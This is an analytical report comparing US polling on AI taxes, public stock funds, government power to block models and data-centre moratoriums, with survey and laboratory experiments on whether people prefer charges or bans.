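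The seven percentages add up to about 200, so respondents ticked two options on average. An unticked box may mean opposition, indifference or that other policies seemed more urgent. 39.9 per cent chose the tax, but the other 60 per cent do not necessarily oppose it. Similarly, the 17.7 per cent figure for a ban probably understates how many people would accept some kind of ban if asked about it alone. That figure is close to the 21 per cent who chose a temporary ban over mandatory standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey. Around a fifth of Americans may prefer prohibition even when milder policies are available, though the two bans are so different that the match could be a coincidence.

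The 35.9 per cent for removing data-centre tax breaks was within four points of the figure for the tax with a dividend. Both options would raise the industry's costs, but only the tax included a payment to respondents. The dividend may therefore have added little to the appeal of making the industry pay, although ending a subsidy is usually easier to argue for than creating a tax.

Verasight surveyed another 1,690 adults on 18–29 June. Of these, 81 per cent said the government should be able to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, and 69 per cent supported requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Senator Sanders's bill would impose this transfer as a one-time tax, and he estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

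Within a single sample, the power to block a model was 12 points more popular than the tax, with 81 per cent support compared with 69 per cent. Almost all of the difference came from Republicans, of whom 80 per cent supported the blocking power and 59 per cent the stock transfer. Among Democrats the figures were 83 and 82 per cent. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, and at least half must have supported both if the people who saw the stock question held the same views on blocking as the whole sample.

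Neither policy is a good substitute for the ones this report compares. Unlike a compute tax, a one-time tax on stock does not make the next training run more expensive. It could still affect training through ownership. The academics who devised the framework behind the bill write in LPE Project that it would give the public a voice inside the companies as owners. The public's representatives might use that voice to slow the company down, or to speed it up and increase the fund. The blocking power applies at release, whereas a training licence would apply earlier.

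Verasight also tested whether Sanders's name affects support for the stock transfer by randomly assigning respondents to a question that named him or one that did not. Support was 69 per cent without his name and 64 per cent with it. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error on this difference is about five points, so chance could just about explain it. Support fell more among Republicans, from 59 per cent without his name to 48 per cent with it, which could account for most of the overall fall. This suggests that some Republicans who back the policy would stop supporting it once they associated it with Sanders, who already has a bill for it in Congress.

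The party figures need some caution. For the question that did not name Sanders, Verasight reports support of 82 per cent among Democrats, 77 per cent among independents and 59 per cent among Republicans. These figures are consistent with overall support of 69 per cent only if at least 44 per cent of respondents were Republicans, or if the sample included a fourth group with much lower support.

TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* objects more broadly that redistribution polls better in the abstract than in its details. It says opponents in a real campaign would argue that the transfer seizes private property, discourages investment and could drive AI development abroad. Sanders introduced his bill on the day the survey began, so few respondents can have heard many of these arguments. Still, the general idea seems to have had support before the bill existed. Ramamurti's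 *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a Blue Rose survey of 12,000 Americans who imagined a world where machines do almost all paid work. The most common view was that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines, and even more people wanted AI companies' profits shared with the public. However, that scenario is much more extreme than the economy of 2026, and nobody in it would lose shares they already owned.

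Distrust of AI companies may help explain the support for both the tax and the blocking power. In the late June survey, 43 per cent thought the companies proposed regulation mainly to benefit themselves, while 9 per cent thought the proposals were genuine attempts to protect the public. Respondents preferred the government to AI companies as the final authority in a safety dispute by 49 per cent to 15. But only 30 per cent trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe, while 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more and the rest chose neither. Many of the 81 per cent who would let officials block models therefore do not have much faith in the officials' judgement. Independent review, which 89 per cent supported, may be more popular because it does not depend on trust in either side.

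### Taxes against 78 other policies

Most polls on AI taxes offer at most a few alternatives. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) covers 79 economic policies, including AI taxes, a national wealth fund, "data dividends" and wage insurance, which usually makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), an American group that develops policies for spreading the gains from AI, tested the policies with Blue Rose Research. Respondents read one very short argument for a policy and one against it, then said whether they supported or opposed it, with no undecided option.

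Of the 79 policies, 61 still had majority support after the arguments. Support exceeded opposition by at least 15 percentage points for 48 policies (roughly 57 per cent to 43, as there was no undecided option) and by at least 40 points for the top dozen (70 per cent to 30).

CSAIP sorted the policies into four groups: taxation, income support, the labour market, and ownership, which presumably includes public wealth funds. Labour-market policies, such as retraining, had significantly more support than any other group. Taxes therefore had less support than the programmes they might fund. CSAIP adds that taxes and ownership schemes are the least familiar ways of dealing with AI's economic effects. If unfamiliarity is the problem, support for them could rise as people hear more about them, but it could also fall as people hear more from opponents.

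Support can differ greatly from one tax to another, so an average for all taxes doesn't show whether a tax on compute is more or less popular than one on profits. CSAIP does report strong support for policies that make AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause, and for training, apprenticeships and care work funded through progressive taxation. People may like the idea of companies paying for a particular harm, or the rich paying for a particular service, more than they like a new tax in itself.

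Policies that mentioned AI were also less popular than those that did not. Of the 48 that mentioned it, 31 had majority support, compared with 30 of the other 31 if CSAIP counted majorities in the same way throughout. CSAIP included the general policies as a baseline, and many of them are probably familiar ideas, so the gap does not show that the word "AI" put people off. But it is evidence against the view that anger at AI companies makes any measure against them popular.

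The tax result is more credible because it does not suit CSAIP's agenda. According to The New Republic, CSAIP has proposed larger contributions from AI firms and new taxes on people who have grown rich from AI. Its method is also stricter than asking a question without any opposing argument, although a single sentence against a tax tests support less than months of advertising would.

Majority support does little to distinguish between policies when most of them have it. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports majorities for every workforce policy it tested, from retraining to public wealth funds, but no clear favourite. For a legislature deciding which of these policies to adopt first, CSAIP's finding that taxes have less support than labour-market programmes is more useful than the 61 majorities.

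### The dispute over Blue Rose's questions

Blue Rose Research, which Gizmodo identifies as pollster David Shor's firm, surveyed 6,594 people about AI and jobs on 11 March 2026. It asked them to assume the government would fund a programme to protect workers from AI-driven job loss, and to say how the government should pay for it. Forty-nine per cent preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, 27 per cent preferred a tax on people with more than $50 million in assets, and 25 per cent were not sure. Half of Trump voters and 47 per cent of Harris voters chose the company tax, though Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to choose the wealth tax.

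In another question, 55 per cent agreed that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates, while 24 per cent said they should profit as much as the free market allows. When Blue Rose asked about the government's priorities, 58 per cent chose help for displaced workers even if it limited tech companies' profits, while 20 per cent chose incentives for innovation even if companies profited while eliminating American jobs.

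The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls Blue Rose's poll a campaign tool. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* argues that the poll offered false choices between workers and companies, because technology that raises productivity has generally raised living standards. It also accuses Blue Rose of leading respondents with loaded language about an economy "rigged for the elite", and of testing a political advertisement that predicts, with no credible basis, that AI will eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years. Blue Rose's report ends by measuring which messages increase support for Democrats, and ITIF considers this the poll's purpose.

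ITIF is right about the question on priorities. Both options have a drawback, but most respondents would mind limits on a company's profits much less than the loss of American jobs. Somebody who thinks AI will create more jobs than it destroys has no suitable answer except "not sure", which 22 per cent chose. The question on responsibility has a further flaw, because it combines a limit on profits with liability for lost jobs, and a respondent might want only one of them.

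The complaint about leading language is weaker for the tax question, which ITIF does not discuss. Blue Rose asked whether the economy is rigged in a December 2025 survey of 6,265 people, three months before it asked about the tax. The advertisement comes from a separate series of video experiments. Neither is likely to have influenced the March answers, unless Blue Rose repeated the material without listing it.

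That question has a different weakness. It offered only two taxes to fund the new programme, so respondents could not choose general taxation, spending cuts or no programme. The 49 per cent is therefore a preference between the two taxes and is weak evidence of how many people want either. CSAIP's survey, which Blue Rose also worked on, came out five months later and avoided some of these problems by giving arguments on both sides and asking respondents whether they supported or opposed each policy. Majorities still backed most of the policies, which suggests that loaded wording is not the only reason for Blue Rose's earlier results.

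Working Families Power's results have similar limits. Its pollsters contacted 2,511 working-class registered voters, with extra interviews in swing districts. They defined class by income, education, type of work, home ownership and savings, which is stricter than the usual method of counting everyone without a degree. At least 80 per cent wanted the government to support retraining and corporations to give notice before replacing jobs with AI and to help pay for the programmes. But the group campaigns for such policies, and one statement that 73 per cent agreed with contrasted AI that works "for working people" with AI that makes "billionaires richer". The tax would also fall on any large corporation that replaced staff with AI, such as a bank or supermarket chain, while a laboratory that trained a frontier model and replaced nobody might owe nothing.

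### How the promised use of the money affects support

Data for Progress asked about the same tax on AI companies with different uses for the revenue, and a majority supported it in each case. Support was 74 per cent when the revenue would fund job training for displaced workers, 74 per cent for a job-creation programme, 70 per cent for more generous unemployment insurance and 59 per cent for a universal basic income. Researchers have studied how the use of revenue affects support more carefully with environmental taxes.

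In the same results, 69 per cent supported giving the government 30 days to review new AI models. A tax that paid for training was slightly more popular than this mild form of oversight, while a tax that paid for a basic income was less popular. Verasight found the opposite order when it asked about a tax on stock and a power to block models. The ranking appears to depend on which tax and which form of oversight the pollster describes, so neither poll can show that Americans prefer one kind of policy to the other.

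These figures may mostly reflect support for the programmes that the taxes would fund. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports a separate Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three-quarters supported guaranteed jobs for people laid off because of AI. The article mentions no tax to pay for those jobs, yet support was almost the same as for the tax that would fund a job-creation programme. Adding a tax on AI companies may therefore lose a popular programme few supporters, but the comparison gives no reason to think that it gains any. The samples and programmes differ, so this is only a rough guide.

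Polls disagree about whether people would rather have cash or services. Just Capital, a research group that polls Americans on how companies should behave, found that 65 per cent think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Support was 75 per cent among Democrats, 62 per cent among Republicans and 57 per cent among independents. A cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits was the first choice in almost every group, but the youngest respondents preferred public ownership stakes, share transfers and investment in retraining and AI safety. Just Capital published these figures in a newsletter without the sample size or question wording, so the differences between groups are weak evidence.

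Blue Rose, by contrast, found that 54 per cent wanted the government to respond to AI job losses by creating good jobs, while 17 per cent wanted it to give people money. Ramamurti also reports a preference for guaranteed jobs over a basic income. The difference may come from which problem the pollsters described. Just Capital asked who should share in new wealth, and a cheque is an obvious way to share it. Blue Rose asked how to protect people who lose their jobs, and many respondents wanted those people to have work. Verasight's list of seven policies mixed the two problems, and the dividend and retraining received almost equal support.

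The same people may prefer public services in answer to one question and cash in answer to another. *Built on Shared Knowledge*, by the research group the Collective Intelligence Project, reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. Asked what they would want for their community if AI automates many jobs, 57 per cent chose free public services and 10 per cent chose cash. Asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent chose cash sent straight to people and only 9 per cent chose government grants or better public services. The group suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to provide them, and 56 per cent of respondents distrusted their government. The sample was young and online and does not represent any country, but the reversal suggests that a promise to spend tax revenue well may be less persuasive than a promise to pay it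 out to people.

Few of these promises specify an amount. A discussion in The Argument points out that a basic income could mean $15,000 a year or $50,000. Payments from an AI tax might be much smaller. If the fund in Sanders's bill reached $7 trillion and paid out 4 per cent a year, each of about 340 million Americans would receive a little over $800. That might disappoint some people who like the idea of a dividend and please others.

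Supporters of a tax designed to slow frontier training would find it harder to make such a promise because, as Gordon and Patel describe, slowing AI conflicts with raising revenue. They could tell voters that the tax is meant to delay more powerful models, but they would then lose the spending programmes that make AI taxes popular in these polls.

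## Data centres: making companies pay or stopping construction

Most Americans would oppose a new data centre near their home. But when one pollster asked voters to choose between halting all construction and allowing it under rules that protect local electricity bills, more than twice as many chose the rules. The public has considered both making companies pay and stopping new computing capacity more often for data centres than for any other part of the AI industry. Views on data centres are an imperfect guide to opinion on compute, because respondents are also thinking about water, bills and noise.

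### Data centres as a stand-in for compute

A moratorium on construction would limit the future supply of compute, and a charge for power lines would make compute more expensive. Neither measure would apply only to training, because the same data centres also run finished models for users. A data centre rejected by one town may be built in the next county instead, so residents can oppose it without wanting the country to have less computing. In a survey covered by E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*, half of adults backed a plan to build more data centres in the United States when the question did not mention President Trump.

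A company that pays for a new power line removes part of the harm to its neighbours, but a tax on a dangerous training run leaves the danger in place unless the tax is high enough to prevent the run. Someone who accepts a data centre because the company covers its costs might therefore see no point in a compute tax.

Opposition to data centres has grown so fast that poll results depend on the month they were taken. *Is America Getting Over Its Data Center Panic?* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Townhall, reports that polling for the news site Heatmap found 42 per cent opposed in September 2025, 75 per cent in August 2026 and 71 per cent in October. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that half of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, up from 28 per cent in January.

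Opposition also varies with the pollster. In June, Reuters (2026) and Ipsos found 57 per cent opposed to a data centre in their community. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by ITIF and the consultancy Public First, in which 46 per cent were opposed and 26 per cent in support. A data centre was still the least popular of the ten local developments in that survey.

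### How the alternative changes support for a halt

A halt to data centre construction is popular when people can only support or oppose it. WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of registered voters in an August poll by Marquette University Law School favoured a one-year ban, including 53 per cent of Republicans. In Oregon, 66 per cent of voters supported a temporary block on construction, according to OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster. A larger share of voters in the same poll, 89 per cent, wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful AI models.

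Some supporters of a moratorium do not object to data centres themselves. In a survey by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, 49 per cent of respondents supported a construction moratorium and 16 per cent opposed it, according to KFGO. Only 34 per cent would oppose a data centre near their home. Axios suggests that a pause might serve as leverage to get answers from the industry and officials about costs and water.

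The closest comparison between making companies pay and stopping construction is a July 2026 Morning Consult poll of 2,202 registered voters, conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI regulation. According to ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), 57 per cent preferred "clear rules", meaning transparency, community input and protections against higher bills, while 23 per cent preferred a moratorium on all new data centres. In a separate question, 58 per cent would allow and 24 per cent would stop a proposed data centre that had to disclose its electricity use, pay the full cost of its electrical infrastructure and go through a public review.

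Among ARI's respondents, 78 per cent supported making companies pay for the grid upgrades they need. But both comparisons combined financial protection with disclosure and a public say, which respondents also cared about. Deals made without public input concerned 77 per cent of them, the same share as higher electricity bills. Payment alone might have drawn fewer people away from the moratorium.

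*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports on a poll that Semafor published in October 2026. It says AI companies can "soften" support for statewide moratoriums by committing to pay related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. This effect is in the same direction as ARI's result but weaker, because support softens rather than reverses.

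In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters two separate questions about a ban on new data centres in their community, changing only the alternative to the ban. Neither question involved payment. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. When it was data centres whose AI systems would have to follow rules, 38 per cent did. The institute listed possible rules on safety, security, transparency and extreme risks, along with job protections such as retraining.

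| Poll | Alternative to stopping construction | Stop | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marquette, in WisBusiness | Oppose a one-year ban | 67% | 33% |
| AI Policy Institute | Local data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| AI Policy Institute | Local data centres with AI rules | 38% | 47% |
| ARI | A data centre that discloses, pays and faces review | 24% | 58% |
| ARI | Clear rules, including protection from higher bills | 23% | 57% |

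The institute's AI rules reduced support for the ban by 19 points, even though none of them would lower electricity bills or save water. Part of the opposition to data centres therefore seems to be about AI itself, or the lack of control over it. Some of the fall may be due to the wording, because respondents also read in the option without rules that users would carry all responsibility for illegal activity, which could have put people off.

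Support for the ban fell by about the same amount in both parties, but from different starting points. When AI rules were offered, Democrats split evenly between the ban and the data centres, at 44 per cent each, while Republicans preferred the data centres by 54 per cent to 29. In the institute's polling, support for a ban on more powerful AI models fell much further, by 42 points, when safety rules were the alternative. This may be because safety rules address most objections to powerful models but only some objections to data centres. Support for a halt was lower with ARI's conditions, which dealt with local costs, than with the institute's AI rules, but the two pollsters used different samples and ARI did not mention the respondent's own community.

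### Opinions of AI or of the building

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute has tested more directly whether people who oppose data centres are really objecting to AI, using a randomised survey experiment that compared data centres with distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but that with a data centre "they are passing judgment on the AI industry at large".

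In such an experiment, researchers randomly assign each respondent a facility to consider, so the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and opinion of AI. If one group reacts differently to a data centre than another does to a landfill, the facility is the reason. But opinions of AI are not randomly assigned, so if people who dislike AI also oppose data centres, the dislike may cause the opposition, or distrust of large companies may cause both. A data centre also differs from a landfill in how new it is, who owns it and how the news covers it. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to describe the same building, with the same water and power use, to every respondent and randomly vary only whether it trains AI models.

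In February 2026, the polling firm Echelon Insights asked 1,002 registered voters whether knowing that a data centre trained AI models would make them more or less likely to support it. Davis's *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers* reports that Republican support for a local data centre was 49 per cent in general but 24 per cent if it was for AI, while Democratic support fell from 23 per cent to 13. This comparison looks mistaken, because the lower figures are probably the shares who answered "more likely", and many others may have kept the opinion they already had. The poll suggests that few people see AI training as a reason to welcome a data centre, but it does not suggest that half of a data centre's supporters would turn against it.

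A Harvard survey suggests otherwise. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about four kinds of local project, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Petrochemical facilities scored 0.37, data centres 0.51, car factories 0.57 and warehouses 0.61. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) concludes that people judge data centres as they judge other big industrial projects. Beliefs about local quality of life were nearly three times as important as any other belief in the analysis.

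The two universities surveyed people at least seven months apart, and opinion had changed a great deal by summer 2026. The Harvard analysis also covered electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, but not opinions of AI, so it could not have found that those opinions mattered. Some respondents may have expressed their dislike of AI by predicting a worse quality of life.

When opponents give reasons in their own words, relatively few mention AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in a March Gallup survey, half of those opposed to a local AI data centre mentioned its effect on local resources and 14 per cent expressed negative views of AI. In an August survey of 1,000 adults reported in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 28 per cent raised environmental harm and 13 per cent broad distrust of AI or its industry. These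 answers may understate the role of AI, because the arguments people hear at local planning meetings are about water and noise. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) finds that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres, and that they are much less pessimistic about other developments.

Changing views of AI are unlikely to explain why opposition to local data centres grew in 2026. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, opposition rose by 12 points in a few months, to 61 per cent, while broader views of AI remained stable. However, more people came to believe that data centres cause local harm. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), a survey of 10,548 adults, found that the share who thought data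 centres mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 30 per cent in January to 49 per cent in August. The shares who thought them mostly bad for the environment and for home energy costs rose by 15 and 12 points.

People's opinion of AI probably influences whether they oppose data centres, but local costs explain more of the recent increase in opposition. If so, polls on data centres overstate how many people want less AI computing for its own sake.

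### The price of local consent

The University of Virginia researchers also asked how much money would win people's support for a local data centre. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults in June, of whom 2,642 did not support one. It asked these respondents what one-time tax rebate, given to every resident, would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, which the institute estimates would cost $240 million in a median-sized county. But 22 per cent of these respondents said it would take more than $1 million.

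If the answers are taken at face value, a $10,000 rebate would raise support from about 17 per cent of the sample to nearly 60 per cent. About 18 per cent would want more than $1 million, which is effectively a refusal. The amounts are unreliable because the question described a negotiation, which gave respondents a reason to ask for more than they would accept. Respondents with household incomes above $150,000 wanted a median of $50,000, so a flat payment would win over poorer residents first.

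People also need to believe that the company will pay. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI have promised to cover their data centres' energy costs under the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of voters want Congress to make the pledge binding, while 15 per cent consider the voluntary version sufficient. *What's in it for me?*, a study by the centre-left think tank Third Way, finds that Americans do not trust technology companies or government to protect their interests when a data centre arrives. A charge set in law may therefore be more acceptable than a voluntary promise to pay the same amount.

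Some objections have little to do with money. In the Rainey Center's polling, net support for data centres rose by 31 points when voters learned that modern ones recycle water. Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, reported in its memo *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) net support of 25 points for data centres that run on clean energy and net opposition of 16 points to those that run on fossil fuels. Rules on how data centres operate may therefore win over people whom a payment would not.

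### What governments and voters have done

Local governments have mostly chosen to stop construction. New Orleans passed a one-year ban on data centres after news of a proposed project, and its council president said they would stay off limits until the city decided how to define them in law. In June 2026, residents of Monterey Park, California, voted on a permanent ban, according to BizPac Review's *Americans really don’t want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026). The National Security Institute estimates that public opposition has stalled or blocked more than $100 billion in projects.

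State governments have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that she would have signed it if it had exempted a data centre that the town of Jay had already approved on a former mill site. New York's legislature also passed a moratorium bill. Heatmap reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had called the matter "a local decision for municipalities", though the state later paused permits for large data centres.

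Texas made data centre companies pay more and also temporarily halted projects. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott withdrew certain tax incentives, restricted water and energy use, and issued guidelines for lowering electricity costs. His order temporarily stopped about 1,800 projects, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. By late October, Abbott was trying to make data centres easier to build, according to Politico reporting cited by Townhall. A temporary halt can therefore give a government time to impose conditions without reducing computing for long.

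In Congress, a bill to make data centres pay for grid upgrades has advanced further than one to stop their construction. In June 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version of Senator Sanders's bill to halt construction until AI safeguards are law (Joyce Foundation, *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update*, 2026). That same month, a House subcommittee passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make large electricity users pay the full extra cost of the grid upgrades they need. It passed by voice vote (FGS Global, *AI Policy Newsletter*, 2026), which usually signals little organised opposition.

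In November 2026, voters went further than most legislatures in restricting data centres. The Conversation reports that they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban on construction in Ohio. That count does not separate statewide measures from local ones, and it includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. Places that put data centres on the ballot were probably more hostile to them than average.

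Even so, the votes show that people will support a halt when the result is binding. Voters on a ballot measure normally answer yes or no, as respondents did in Marquette's poll, rather than choose between a ban and a data centre that pays its own costs. The votes are therefore compatible with ARI's finding that most voters would prefer conditions to a moratorium if they could have them.

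## Experiments in which people choose between a price and a ban

In surveys about city traffic, soft drinks and power plants, people usually prefer bans or standards to charges, partly because they expect bans and standards to work better or cost less. In a laboratory market where taxes and limits worked equally well and cost the same, participants did not clearly prefer limits. None of these experiments was about AI, and most tested measures that would restrict or charge the respondents themselves, whereas a compute tax or a training licence would apply to a few companies.

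### Charges and bans on driving and sugar

In *Prices or bans*, Andor, Eßer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,040 German adults in September and October 2024. They first asked about two goals, less car traffic in city centres and less sugar consumption. About 60 per cent of respondents supported the traffic goal and 80 per cent the sugar goal, but only about half wanted the government to act on either.

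The researchers then told respondents to assume that Germany had made a binding decision to pursue each goal and was now debating how to reach it. This separated opinions of the policy from opinions of the goal, because someone who opposes a toll in an ordinary poll may dislike tolls or may not want less traffic.

Respondents made their choices on what the researchers call a Policy Price List. In each row of a list, they chose between a ban, which stayed the same, and a charge, which rose from row to row. The city toll went from €2 to €10 a trip over five rows, and the charge on sugary soft drinks from 10 to 50 cents a litre, when a litre cost a little over €1.

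Everyone completed four lists, because each goal had a milder and a stricter ban. The milder traffic ban would keep some cars out of the centre on certain days, depending on the last digit of their number plates. The stricter one would close the centre to almost all motor vehicles, with exceptions for residents and deliveries. For sugar, the milder measure would ban advertising for sugary drinks and limit where supermarkets could display them, and the stricter one would cap the drinks' sugar content. Anyone who wanted neither option could only answer "don't know" or decline to answer.

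The bans were more popular. Among the roughly 1,000 respondents who received no further information, an average of 64 per cent chose the ban and 27 per cent the charge on the sugar lists. On the traffic lists, 47 per cent chose the ban and 31 per cent the toll. The rest opted out.

Few people preferred one instrument on principle. About 7 per cent of respondents chose the ban in all 20 rows, and 2.6 per cent always chose the charge. Sticking to one instrument was more common within a single list. For sugar, for example, half of respondents preferred the cap at every price, and another 14 per cent always preferred the charge.

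Andor and colleagues suggest that bans were more popular for sugar because people who struggle to cut down may benefit more from a restriction than from a price. They also note that people may see driving as a necessity and soft drinks as a choice. The measures also differed in whom they would bind. Both sugar bans would restrict manufacturers, advertisers or shops, while shoppers would pay the charge. Drivers would bear either traffic measure. A training licence would bind producers, as the sugar cap would, but producers would also pay a compute tax. The sugar results therefore probably overstate how much the public would prefer a licence to a tax on AI companies.

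The sample came from a panel that people cannot volunteer to join, an advantage over most of the AI polls. However, the average respondent was about 62, and fewer than 2 per cent were in their twenties.

### Why a higher price can win or lose support

When the toll rose from €2 to €10, the share choosing it over the number-plate ban fell from 49 to 28 per cent, and the share choosing it over a car-free centre fell from 38 to 20 per cent. Support for the sugar charge grew as the charge rose, from 27 to 36 per cent against the advertising ban and from 23 to 29 per cent against the sugar cap. Most of that gain came in the last row, when the charge went from 40 to 50 cents, so some respondents may have been waiting for the highest charge on offer.

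Respondents also rated each measure on five-point scales, and their ratings help explain the difference. In the table, 5 is the most favourable rating and 3 is neutral.

| Measure | Effective | Fair | Effect on own finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll of €2 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Toll of €10 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Number-plate driving ban | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Largely car-free centre | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
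| Sugar charge of 10 cents | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Sugar charge of 50 cents | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Advertising and display ban | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Sugar cap | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

Respondents thought a €10 toll would reduce traffic barely more than a €2 toll, but considered it much less fair. They thought the higher sugar charge would work better than the lower one and be almost as fair. Raising a price can therefore increase support if people believe it makes the policy work, but reduce support if they see only the added cost.

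Among people who switched from the ban to the charge as the price rose, about 80 per cent or more wanted the government to intervene, compared with around half of those who always chose the ban, always chose the charge or switched the other way. Andor and colleagues interpret the first group as people who want whatever works best.

### Stricter bans and resistance to any measure

Making the ban stricter increased the share of respondents who chose it at every price, by 8 percentage points for sugar and 11 for traffic. Earlier research had generally found that people prefer softer policies. Andor and colleagues suggest that their method explains the difference, because their respondents knew that one of the two measures would go ahead. People who must accept some restriction may prefer an effective one, and respondents rated the stricter bans as more effective. They also write that respondents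 thought the stricter bans less fair, but in their table of ratings the stricter bans have higher fairness scores for both goals.

The car-free centre is stricter than the number-plate rule, but it exempts residents and deliveries. The number-plate rule keeps people out on certain days regardless of how much they need their cars. Some respondents may have preferred the car-free centre because it seemed less arbitrary.

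The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between safety standards and a temporary ban, but did not tell them to assume that both would restrain AI equally. The many who chose standards may therefore have wanted less restraint on AI, rather than a gentler way to achieve the same restraint.

The researchers also measured trait reactance, a person's general tendency to resist limits on their freedom. They expected people high in reactance to prefer charges, because a driver who pays a toll can still drive. Instead, the third of respondents with the highest reactance were 15 to 17 percentage points more likely than the lowest third to refuse to choose. People who resent both a toll and a ban have little reason to pick one. Andor and colleagues conclude that reactance mainly predicts whether people support the goal and has little to do with which instrument they prefer.

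That conclusion relies on treating a refusal to choose as opposition to the goal. The two are related, since 29 per cent of respondents who did not support a goal refused, compared with 9 per cent of those who did. But the paper's text says that highly reactant people were more likely to choose the stricter bans at every price, while its table shows they were 10 points less likely to do so and 5 points more likely to always choose the charge. If the table is correct, reactance did influence the choice between a charge and a strict ban, much as the researchers had expected.

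### Votes on taxes, subsidies and limits

Cherry, Kallbekken and Kroll found a different order of preference in the laboratory market they describe in *The Acceptability of Efficiency-enhancing Environmental Taxes, Subsidies and Regulation*. Participants supported subsidies more than taxes, and taxes more than limits on quantity.

In spring 2011, 95 people at Colorado State University took part in an experiment in groups of five. In each round, a participant could buy up to eight units of a fictitious good at 38 tokens each. The first unit was worth 85 tokens to the buyer, and each further unit was worth less, down to 15 for the eighth. Every purchase also cost the other four members 3 tokens each, much as one person's pollution harms others.

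A buyer who ignored this harm would buy six units, because the sixth was worth 40 tokens and the seventh only 30. If everyone did so, each person would gain 127 tokens from their own purchases and lose 72 because of other people's, for net earnings of 55. If everyone stopped at four units, each would gain 118 and lose 48, for net earnings of 70.

The researchers offered three ways to reach the better result: a tax of 12 tokens on each unit, a subsidy of 12 tokens for each unit a participant did not buy, or a limit of four units per person. They returned the tax revenue to the group in equal shares and collected the cost of the subsidy in the same way, so each measure would raise earnings from 55 to 70 tokens once people adjusted. They also offered weaker versions (a tax or subsidy of 6 tokens, or a limit of five units) that would raise earnings to 65 tokens.

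After five practice rounds without any policy, participants voted nine times, and the winning option applied for the next three rounds. The table gives the share of votes for the measure named first in each row.

| Vote | Tax | Subsidy | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full measure or no policy | 47.5% | 55.7% | 44.2% |
| Half measure or no policy | 57.5% | 55.7% | 66.3% |
| Full measure or half measure | 62.5% | 85.7% | 48.4% |

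About half of the votes went against full measures that would have left the voters better off. Economists call this tax aversion when the measure is a tax, but Cherry and colleagues argue that it is a broader dislike of market intervention, because people also voted against subsidies and limits. The stakes were small, since a full measure earned voters only 15 US cents a round more than no policy.

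The evidence that people prefer taxes to limits is weaker than the evidence on subsidies. In the researchers' statistical model, support was 21 points lower for limits than for taxes, and 13 points higher for subsidies than for taxes. But across all three kinds of vote, taxes won 56 per cent of votes and limits won 53 per cent. Every group voted on limits in the middle of the session, so the model cannot cleanly separate a dislike of limits from the effect of timing.

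Weakening the measure increased support most for limits. When the alternative was no policy, raising the limit from four units to five increased support by 22 points, while halving the tax added 10 points and halving the subsidy added none. The five-unit limit was also the most popular of the six measures in that comparison. The researchers see this as a sign that people object to coercion, because a limit of five takes away only one of the six units they would otherwise buy. A compute cap set slightly above the largest existing training run might similarly attract people who would reject a tight one, though it would also do less to slow AI.

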